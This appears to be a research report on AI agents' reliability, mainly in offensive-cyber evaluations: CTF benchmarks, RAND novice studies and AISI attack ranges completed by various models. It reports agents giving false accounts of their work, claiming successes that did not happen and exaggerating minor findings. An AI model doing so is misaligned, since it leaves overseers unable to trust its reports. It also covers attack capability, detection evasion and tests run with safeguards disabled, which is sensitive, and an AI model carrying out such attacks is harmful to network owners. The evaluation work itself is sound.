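The formula p^N assumes that a single error ends the run. Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show what changes when agents can repair errors. At each step, a run is either on course or carrying an uncorrected error. A run that is on course picks up an error with probability q. A run that carries an error returns to course with probability r, fails for good with probability b, or takes the error into the next step. If the task is long enough, the chance that an error proves fatal is

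b / (b + r)

Suppose that q is 3% and b is 5%. If the agent never repairs anything, only 11% of runs last 100 steps without failing, and more than half of those contain an unrepaired error. If r is 25%, the agent repairs five out of six errors, and 64% of runs last 100 steps. All three values are hypothetical.

Repair matters because long runs almost always contain an error. At an error rate of 3% per step, 95% of 100-step runs have at least one error, so in nearly all the runs that finish on course, the agent repaired at least one.

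Avoiding errors would help as much as repairing them. In this model, an agent that repairs half its errors survives 100 steps 31% of the time, and so does an agent that repairs none but makes half as many. An agent that repairs none would match the 64% if it made errors on about 0.6% of steps instead of 3%. In practice, repair may have more room to improve than avoidance. In the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, agents followed a correct step with another correct step about 95 to 97% of the time, but recovered from fewer than a third of their first mistakes.

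### Do past errors make later ones likelier?

The model treats each error alike, but one error may raise the chance of the next. Wang and colleagues cite an older result in which GPT-4, editing code in a scaffold called SWE-agent, eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but with only 57.2% once an attempt had failed.

Rahman and colleagues found a much stronger link between errors in neighbouring steps. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in terminal work. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%, or 11 to 14 times as high.

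Part of that increase could come from differences between runs. Suppose errors had no effect on later steps, but agents got 2% of steps wrong in 90% of runs and 40% wrong in the other 10%. Most wrong steps would then come from the error-prone runs. Across all runs, a step would be wrong 28% of the time after a wrong step and 4% of the time after a correct one, a more than sixfold difference.

Lee's comparison reduces this problem by holding the model and the task fixed. A tool call outside the usual path made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, more than doubling the normal rate. That multiple is far smaller than 11 to 14, which fits the idea that difficulty explains some of the larger figure. However, the two measures differ because an unusual tool call is not necessarily a mistake.

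To test cause directly, Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment with the running-total task described earlier. They replaced a model's previous answers with a made-up record in which they controlled the share of wrong answers, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy dropped even when the record contained no errors, the cause was the length of the text. Any further drop as they added errors had to come from the errors themselves, an effect they call self-conditioning.

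Accuracy fell both as the record grew longer and as more of the answers in it were wrong. Larger models coped better with length, and very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct. But even these models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose. One possible reason for this self-conditioning is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and the likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error.

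When Qwen3 models reasoned in writing before answering, however, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every previous answer in the record was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training that rewards correct results may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern, or that the models may have benefited from starting each turn without their earlier reasoning in their context.

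That result came from 2025 models doing arithmetic and may not carry over fully to agents. A reasoning model can ignore a wrong total in its history and work out the next step afresh, but a file it has damaged or a false fact its plan depends on is harder to ignore. Reasoning may therefore stop a model from imitating its earlier errors but leave their consequences in place, which would explain why errors still cluster in the runs of newer agents.

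### How consistent are the newest models?

Long tasks mix many causes of failure, so some researchers measure consistency on short, easy tasks. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants, with tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture or rearranging text by a simple rule. Models answered without tools, and reliably solving a family meant getting all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in total.

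The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The table shows two pairs of older and newer models. Its last column is the single-try score raised to the power of 16.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct if every try had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
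| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |

All four models did much better than they would have if their errors were independent, because their failures were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case, with 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times. Almost all its failures therefore came from questions it got wrong every time. Across all 18 models tested, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model always failed and half to variation between tries.

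The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions, because it includes only questions that at least one model in a trial group had failed. Errors of visual perception also caused 73% of wrong answers. On text-only question families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure.

### Has reliability improved more slowly than accuracy?

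The main evidence on how agents' reliability has changed comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and ran each task five times. Overall reliability barely improved on GAIA, a test of web research and other multi-step assistance, and improved moderately on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. Agents that could solve a task still often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones.

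Some of their other results are more encouraging. Recent models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely, and the models broke fewer rules. Most models also coped well when the researchers deliberately made tools fail, although many still did worse when the instructions were reworded. Agents may handle obvious faults better than subtle ones. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

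The way Rabanser and colleagues score consistency also matters. For a task on which an agent succeeds with probability p, their score is

(2p − 1)²

This is why an agent that always fails gets the top consistency score, while one that succeeds half the time gets 0. If a new model raises the success rate on a task from 10% to 70%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0.16, even though its chance of succeeding five times in a row rises from 0.001% to 17%. The score is designed to measure consistency separately from accuracy, so it can stay flat while agents become much more likely to succeed repeatedly.

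Reliability, measured by repeated success, has recently kept pace with single-try performance. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the failure rate on *Humanity's First Exam* fell by about a third on a single try and by more than half on the 16-answer measure. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, both failure rates fell by about half. Longer reasoning also helps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reliably solved 35% of the families at its low reasoning setting and 68% at its highest.

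Much of the disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. Each exam question takes a person about a minute and needs no tools. GAIA, where Rabanser and colleagues found the least progress, requires agents to browse the web, handle files and combine the results over many steps, which leaves far more room for an early error to go uncorrected.

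## How often do agents solve single hacking challenges?

In about two years, agents have gone from failing basic hacking exercises to solving most expert-level ones. A single challenge requires less of an agent than a whole attack because it has one target and one goal, though it may still take dozens of commands. Published scores measure success in different ways. Some count one attempt at each challenge, some average several attempts, and others count a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds.

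### From beginner to expert challenges

In early 2024, according to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. An agent using GPT-4o and working alone failed 16 of the 22 basic tasks in *AutoPenBench* (2024), a penetration-testing benchmark. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities when it had a description of each, but only 7% without one.

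Scores on Cybench, a public set of 40 CTF challenges from four competitions, have risen quickly. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* puts the top score at 10% in early 2024 and 82% in November 2025, with the sharpest rise in the second half of 2025. (Irregular is a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, sometimes with their developers.) Many of these scores come from developers' own reports, which don't always cover the same challenges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on single attempts at 35 of the 40 challenges, according to *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results, so Cybench can no longer measure further improvement.

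Results were more uneven in contests against people. In March 2025, Anthropic entered its model Claude in a contest, and Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges and placed 30th of 161 teams. A few weeks later, Claude solved no challenges in PlaidCTF, a harder contest, despite many attempts, and none in the qualifying round for the DEF CON contest. Trying again did not help, so the limit on challenges of that difficulty in spring 2025 was capability.

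Another weakness of public challenges is that people publish the solutions. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), which used three public practice machines, warns that models may have seen the solutions in training, so solving a machine does not prove that an agent found the way in by reasoning. Private tests reduce this problem and show a similar rise.

AISI found that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. That figure is an average over five runs per task, each with a budget of up to 50 million tokens. Because it also averages across tasks, it doesn't show how reliable the model was on any one of them.

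Success rates on the hardest of Irregular's private challenges stayed near zero until mid-2025, then rose to about 60% by late autumn. These rates are averages over the leading models of the time, so the best model may have scored higher. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, scaffolds and training data.

### Current models

The table gives more recent figures, comparing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The results come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reviews OpenAI's own figures. SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. FrontierCyber sets goals on real software and hardware that have no deliberately planted flaws.

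| Test | What the figure counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, simulated network attacks | Average success rate | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Average success rate | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular, evasion | Average success rate | 51% | 52% |
| SRE-Bench | First attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| SRE-Bench | Best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
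| FrontierCyber | Challenges solved, out of 226 | 34 (15%) | 86 (38%) |

The SRE-Bench results help separate inability from unreliability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 44.1% of first attempts and failed 31.3% of the tasks on all four attempts, so about seven in ten of its first-attempt failures were on tasks it never solved. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, failed 12% of first attempts but only 0.8% of the tasks on all four, so more than nine in ten of its first-attempt failures were on tasks it solved on another attempt. Its remaining weakness on this test is almost entirely unreliability, and a few retries remove most of it.

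Evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, is an exception to the general progress. GPT-6 Astra's average score in evasion was barely higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which matters for attacks on networks with active defenders. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges in Irregular's first three categories at least once. Since it averaged 100% in the two categories other than evasion, both unsolved challenges must have tested evasion.

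On FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. Irregular does not report how many attempts these figures are based on. It grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, and both models did better on the hard group than on the medium one. People therefore seem to be poor at predicting which challenges will be difficult for an AI model.

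A model can score perfectly on one benchmark and poorly on a similar one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, but noze lists 39% on a version covering June to August 2026. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. The highest scores also come from tests with the public product's safeguards switched off.

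Epoch AI, a research group, points out that nearly saturated benchmarks hid a large difference in exploit development between GPT-5.5 and the stronger of two versions of Mythos Preview. June 2026 figures in Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* show the same effect. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, scored 85.6% on CyberGym, less than four points above the ordinary model. On the harder ExploitGym, it scored 39.5%, compared with 26% for the ordinary model.

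### Three hundred test servers

Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (June 2026) reported that agents had broken into test servers with success rates of up to 69.3%. The figure comes from *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built ten servers around each of 30 publicly known vulnerabilities, making 300 in all. Half of the servers ran one secure service beside the vulnerable one, and the other half ran three. The agent received the server's address and general-purpose security tools, but no information about what the server was running. It had to gain control of the server within limits such as 40 steps or 40 minutes.

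Luo and colleagues gave each of 19 models three attempts at each server and counted the server as solved if any attempt succeeded. The 69.3% is the score of the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on the simpler 150 of the 300 servers. It solved 68.7% of the 150 busier ones, where Qwen2.5-72B had the lowest score, 10.7%.

These scores don't measure how reliable the models were. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's success rate per attempt could have been anywhere from 23%, if it succeeded only once on each server it solved, to 69%, if it succeeded all three times. The 300 servers are also built around only 30 vulnerabilities, so a model that knows how to exploit one vulnerability may solve most of the ten servers that share it.

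Extra services made little difference. On average, models did about 7% better on the simpler servers, though two models did slightly better on the busier ones. Their advantage came from cases where they succeeded on only one of three attempts at the busier server, and Luo and colleagues attribute it to chance.

The failed runs suggest both unreliability and missing capability. Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of failures to tools that could not identify or exploit the vulnerability, and 42% to models that used adequate tools badly. Retrying may help an agent that misused a good tool, but may not help one that had the wrong tools. Much of the missing capability was therefore in the scaffold rather than the model. Scores also correlated strongly with the models' general ability (0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the busier ones).

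The experiment is limited because its newest models date from December 2025, nobody was defending the servers, and success required getting into only one machine.

### The same target a hundred times

Few studies repeat a test often enough to measure reliability. Erdem cites a survey that found earlier studies typically ran each model one to ten times. With so few runs, luck has a large effect on the measured success rate. For example, a model that succeeds 85% of the time has a 44% chance of succeeding in all of its first five runs.

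Erdem attacked one purpose-built target 100 times with each of four older or smaller models. The target had three vulnerable services, and a run counted as a full success only if the agent exploited all three. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite exploited all three in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and the small open model qwen2.5-coder:14b in 25. With 100 runs per model, each success rate is uncertain by up to about ten percentage points.

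The models failed for different reasons. The small open model marked the task complete too early in 52 runs, and GPT-4o-mini reached the 25-round limit in 23 runs. All 39 of Claude Sonnet 4's failed runs ended early because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. It succeeded in every run that wasn't interrupted, so its 61% score reflects the reliability of the service as much as that of the model.

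The target was easy, however. The instructions listed the stages of the attack and the tools to use, and the scaffold prompted the agent to move on when it got stuck. These results show that even modest models can repeat a simple attack fairly often with that much guidance. They are only weak evidence of how agents would perform on targets where they have to work out their own plan.

Newer models can be just as consistent on much longer tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of self-contained challenges, the six longest of which take human experts eight to twelve hours each. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens for each. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. It also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit, so the limit had caused its earlier failures, not unreliability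 or missing skill. Six tasks are too few to show that either model is dependable on long challenges in general.

### When the agent has to find its own way in

Most challenges point the agent at a particular target. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* examined how agents perform without that help. The researchers built ten websites with flaws based on real security failures and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them. An experienced human tester first confirmed that every challenge was solvable.

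When the researchers directed the agents to one website at a time, each model solved the same nine challenges at least once. On three of the nine, agents succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs. Wiz Research and Irregular still count these as solved, because a run costs about $2 and four or five runs will probably produce a success. Including failed runs, each success cost less than $1 on six challenges and between $1 and $10 on the other three.

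The researchers then gave the agents the whole domain that hosted the challenges, without an entry point, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. The agents often found several flags but not all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They were less efficient because they jumped from site to site instead of following up promising leads, but the extra cost was small in absolute terms, at $1 to $10 per success.

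No agent solved the tenth challenge in any run. It required looking for information outside the target website, which the agents never considered. This points to a missing capability more than to bad luck, although a different instruction might have changed the result. The models also date from 2025, and Wiz Research and Irregular note that later ones work more independently.

### Novices with chatbots and novices with agents

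Two studies by RAND, a nonprofit research institute, show how much changed between the chatbots of 2025 and the agents of spring 2026. In the first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 people, from novices to people with technical backgrounds, to work with or without AI. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges, and those with AI could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

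The results measure how many people finished, not how often an agent succeeded. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, but the effects on completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. AI helped novices mostly on the first questions, by getting them started. The models' safeguards also slowed people down, and half of those with AI had at least one request refused.

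In the second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the first study had failed the harder ones despite having up to eight hours. The researchers used simple instructions that required almost no security knowledge, and intervened only when a process stopped responding.

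The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using an agent, because the models were newer too. The second study also didn't test novices, so the conclusion that novices could now do this rests on how simple the instructions were. Sperisen and colleagues report that every challenge was solved at least once but don't say how many attempts were made, so their result shows that agents can solve the challenges but not how reliably they do so. In at least one case, a model also benefited from progress that a different model had already made on the target.

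Still, the change is too large to dismiss. A person using a chatbot has to understand its advice, carry it out and report the results, and the first study suggests that people struggled with this. Better models may explain some of the improvement, but because an agent does all these steps itself, a user's lack of skill no longer prevented success on these challenges.

### Why a high score need not predict a complete attack

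Most single challenges are short compared with a whole attack. AISI's longest take experts up to twelve hours, but each tests a narrow set of skills in a self-contained setting. In a whole attack, an agent also has to remember what it has learned about many machines, choose among them and recover when a plan fails. At the end of 2025, Irregular found models good at individual commands and next steps but unreliable at strategy, especially in large environments. Tech Times cites an earlier benchmark in which models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but 20% to 40% in multi-step exercises.

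Challenges also have a known solution, so an agent that has failed for an hour can be sure that a way in exists and that it makes sense to continue. On a real network, the machine it is attacking may have no usable flaw, and the agent has to decide when to give up. That decision can be hard. When Wiz Research and Irregular used an agent to investigate a real security breach, it spent an hour and about 500 tool calls on the three starting points they gave it without finding the cause. A human investigator searched more widely and found it in about five minutes. This was only one case, but the agent's persistence, which helps in a CTF, was a disadvantage there.

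Finding a flag also lets the agent confirm that it has succeeded. Wiz Research and Irregular found that, without a flag, agents reported false successes, exaggerated minor findings and had trouble recognising which access mattered. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* describes the same problem in the security company Forescout's tests on real software, where every model produced at least one run with a false finding. In a long attack, such an error would carry over into later stages. The problem is smaller where an agent can check its result directly, for example by confirming that it can run a command on the target.

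High scores on single challenges can hide large differences in what agents can do over a whole attack. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and 85% on two of Irregular's three kinds of short challenge, not far behind GPT-6 Astra's 100%. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest cyber range, which GPT-6 Astra solved in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

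## How often do agents complete a whole attack on a simulated network?

Until April 2026, no model in AISI's tests had completed a whole attack on one of its cyber ranges. That December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range in every run that finished. These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that agents can't carry out long attacks. But they come from about ten runs per model on only three small networks, none with an active defender, and they depend on how much text and time each run could use.

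### The first complete attacks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the institute's 32-step range, The Last Ones, as a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. Experts built weaknesses into the network and arranged them in a fixed sequence, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in from outside. The network has no defenders or defensive software, and an agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms on a real network.

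In April, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. The model completed the whole attack in three runs and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, completed it in none of its ten runs and averaged 16 steps.

AISI soon reported more completions, first saying that GPT-5.5 had completed two of ten runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In its May update, AISI gave that figure as three and reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed six of ten.

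The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system in 7 steps. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it. AISI cautioned that this failure did not necessarily show weakness with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the parts that simulate ordinary IT. The newer version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three runs out of ten.

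### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range that it expected to stay difficult for some time. The range simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and its designers followed many standard defensive practices. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists protections that include single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. The most important difference from The Last Ones is that AISI planted no route to the goal. It gave the agent only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

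AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed in every run.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models succeeded every time, so the completion rate can't show any improvement, but the newer one needed little more than a third of the time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) warns against quoting the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, as typical. Thesis9 also corrects news coverage that compared those five hours with AISI's five months. AISI spent the five months building the test, so the comparison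 doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

A configuration mistake in the test gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but in effect they began as attackers who already had a foothold. The 12 out of 12 success rate therefore covers only the later part of an attack. An agent that could break in from outside only half the time would complete at most half of its attacks from start to finish, however reliable it was afterwards. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

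The simulated network also differed from real ones in ways that limit the results. It was smaller than most corporate networks and ran entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud services, real users or accumulated old software. Thesis9 points out that a small network offers fewer ways in but is easier to navigate. AISI had also switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was narrow, so the runs don't show whether the models could have kept their access or done damage.

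Each machine's automated protection was running, but no person or AI system monitored the network or responded to alerts, so the test doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which means the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

Having no internet access put the models at a disadvantage, and Zorz reports AISI's view that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes what the models could do on this network with more help, but it doesn't follow that they would do as well on a network with defenders.

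### What a dozen runs can establish

Ten runs are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. If a model succeeds in three of ten, the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would fail all ten runs about half the time, while one with a rate of 65% would usually complete six or seven.

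| Range | Model | Runs completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
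| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

A difference of a few runs can be weak evidence of improvement. Mythos Preview went from three completions to six between versions, but if both versions had the same true success rate of around 50%, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which is better evidence that it had improved.

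A perfect record also does not establish near-perfect reliability. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 28% chance of completing 12 runs in a row. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate were 74%, the lower end of the interval, it would have about a 5% chance of completing all of its next ten runs. To rule out a rate below 99% by the same standard, AISI would need about 370 successes in a row, which would cost roughly $60,000 at the median price.

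The intervals also account only for chance variation between runs on one network. Every run on Zero Energy faced the same machines with the same flaws. If GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed on half of all networks of this kind and always fail on the other half, AISI would still have had an even chance of recording 12 successes in 12 runs. Detecting this would require testing the model on more networks rather than running it more times on Zero Energy.

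### Does every step carry the same risk?

The April results on The Last Ones fit the formula p^N poorly. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with the 18 expected if steps were independent and equally likely to succeed. Its seven failed runs also got further than expected. If the formula were right, they would get that far only about 6% of the time.

Two other models deviate in the same direction. The formula predicts a completion rate of 46% for an average of 22 steps and 22% for an average of 16. GPT-5.5 also averaged around 22 steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, yet completed only two or three runs in ten. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and completed no runs, when the formula predicts about two. The formula gives about a 9% chance of no completions, so that result could easily be bad luck. Still, all three models finished less often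 than their average progress would predict if every step were equally hard, which suggests that some of the later steps are much harder than the early ones.

A single hard step would be enough to produce almost exactly the results AISI recorded for Mythos Preview in April. Suppose an agent gets past step 22 only 40% of the time but gets past each of the other 31 steps 99% of the time. It would complete 29% of its runs and average 22 steps. This example is invented, and many other combinations would fit as well. If all the steps are equally hard, the agent has to become more reliable across all of them before its completion rate rises much. But if one step causes most of the failures, as in this example, learning to get past it as reliably as the others would raise the completion rate from 29% to 72%.

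Cooling Tower gives a stronger test, because the newer Mythos Preview ran on both ranges. Its six completions in ten runs on The Last Ones imply a success rate of 98.4% per step. At that rate, it should complete Cooling Tower's seven steps 89% of the time, but it did so in only three of ten runs. Small samples don't explain the gap, because even the lowest plausible completion rate on The Last Ones, 26%, implies a 75% completion rate over seven steps of the same difficulty, which is above the highest plausible rate on Cooling Tower, 65%.

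The steps on Cooling Tower must therefore be harder, larger or both. The designers of each range decide what counts as a "step", so an agent's success rate per step on one network doesn't carry over to another. The formula still illustrates why long attacks are fragile, but it can't predict the completion rate on a new network from the number of steps.

### Steps completed and attacks completed

The average number of steps completed doesn't show how often an agent finishes an attack. If ten runs average 22 out of 32 steps, all ten could have stopped at step 22, or six could have finished and the other four stopped early. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can take over a network needs the completion rate. But when no model finishes, the average is the only sign of progress, as it was on The Last Ones until April.

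A small rise in the average can also accompany a large rise in the completion rate. Suppose that three runs out of ten finish all 32 steps and the other seven stop at step 28. If the agent improves enough that all ten finish, the average rises only from 29.2 to 32 steps, while the completion rate rises from 30% to 100%. Conversely, a model that gets to step 16 instead of step 8 has doubled its average but still completes no attacks.

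Token budgets affect both measures. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes AISI's plot of steps against tokens for The Last Ones, in which older models such as GPT-4o levelled off early while the newest were still climbing steeply past a million tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million, the largest budget it tried. A run counts as a failure whether the agent ran out of tokens while still making progress or made an error it couldn't repair.

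The Zero Energy results show how much success rates depend on the budget. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 73.1 million tokens, so if AISI had stopped every run at 73 million, about half of the 12 runs would have counted as failures. With a 24-hour limit, most of GPT-6 Astra's runs would have counted as failures too, since its median was 42.6 hours. Both models would have had lower success rates without being any more prone to error. A success rate on a range therefore means little without the budget, and comparisons between ranges with different budgets can mislead.

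The averages also come from different numbers of runs. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs at the full budget in April, but several older models, including Opus 4.5, had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five up to 100 million. The older models' scores at high budgets are therefore less certain.

### Fewer slips, or a new ability?

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, and its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished. On the missing-capability view, Sol couldn't do some necessary part of the attack and Astra could. On the broken-chain view, both models could do every part, but Sol made too many errors to complete the attack.

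If Sol failed ten runs, its true success rate could still have been as high as 31%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's could be as low as 74%. If the chance of success is p^N, a rise from 31% to 74% would require the error rate per step to fall by a factor of about four, however many steps the attack took. That is a large but not absurd improvement for one generation of models. On the short vulnerability challenges described earlier, Irregular measured average success rates of 85% for Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. At those rates, an attack that required 20 independent tasks of that difficulty would succeed 4% of the time with Sol and every time with GPT-6 Astra.

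The models' behaviour during the runs points more towards a new ability. Thesis9 quotes AISI's finding that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its ranges before. On The Last Ones, an agent can succeed by recognising planted weaknesses and using known methods. Zero Energy had no planted weaknesses, so an agent that could only apply known methods might fail every time, no matter how carefully it worked.

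A third possibility is that Sol was too slow. AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. In that case, Sol scored zero because of the limit on its runs, not because it lacked the ability or made fatal errors. Knowing where its runs stopped and how much of the budget remained would help to distinguish the three explanations.

A new ability seems the best explanation for most of the jump, mainly because of the research behaviour and because the change was so complete. If random slips had been the main obstacle, some model would probably have solved Zero Energy in a few runs out of ten, as Mythos Preview did with The Last Ones. But AISI tested only three models, and may have missed one from the stage in between.

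Success on one hardened network also does not show that GPT-6 Astra can defeat hardened systems in general. Irregular found that the model's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two results are compatible because "hardened" can describe very different targets. Zero Energy had a good defensive design but lacked some protections and gave the attacker a head start, whereas Irregular's assessment included real software and hardware products.

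### Open-weight models

The models with the best results on AISI's ranges are closed, so users can reach them only through services the developers control. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and can usually remove its safeguards. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on The Last Ones with the same budget of 100 million tokens and ten runs each.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest closed models when it came out. Both open models did better on AISI's short challenges, where GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5.

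So the open models were further behind on a whole attack than on separate skills. That would happen if staying on course over a long attack were a separate difficulty, but AISI treats the comparison as weak evidence because it has few ranges. It also warns that a record of steps against tokens can't show why a model stalls. The model may lack the skill for the next step, or it may have the skill but lose track of the plan.

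The open models were cheaper to run. A full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are per run, whether or not the attack is completed, so a low price doesn't help if the model stalls every time.

### Booz Allen's index

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (August 2026) compared 18 American and Chinese models on one corporate-style network. Booz Allen sells cyber services and urges the US government to invest in AI for both attack and defence, so it has a commercial interest in finding that the danger is already here. The report's scoring is stricter than that interest might suggest, because it relied on network traffic and security logs instead of the models' own reports. The models had no scaffold beyond the ability to issue commands one at a time.

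Each model attacked the network both with a stolen employee login and from outside with no login. Four models took full control at least once with the stolen login: Claude Mythos, Grok-4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2. Claude Mythos did so in every attempt, and it was the only model that also took full control from outside. Booz Allen therefore says that one model in 18 can carry out the whole attack, though the count would be four if one success with a stolen login were enough.

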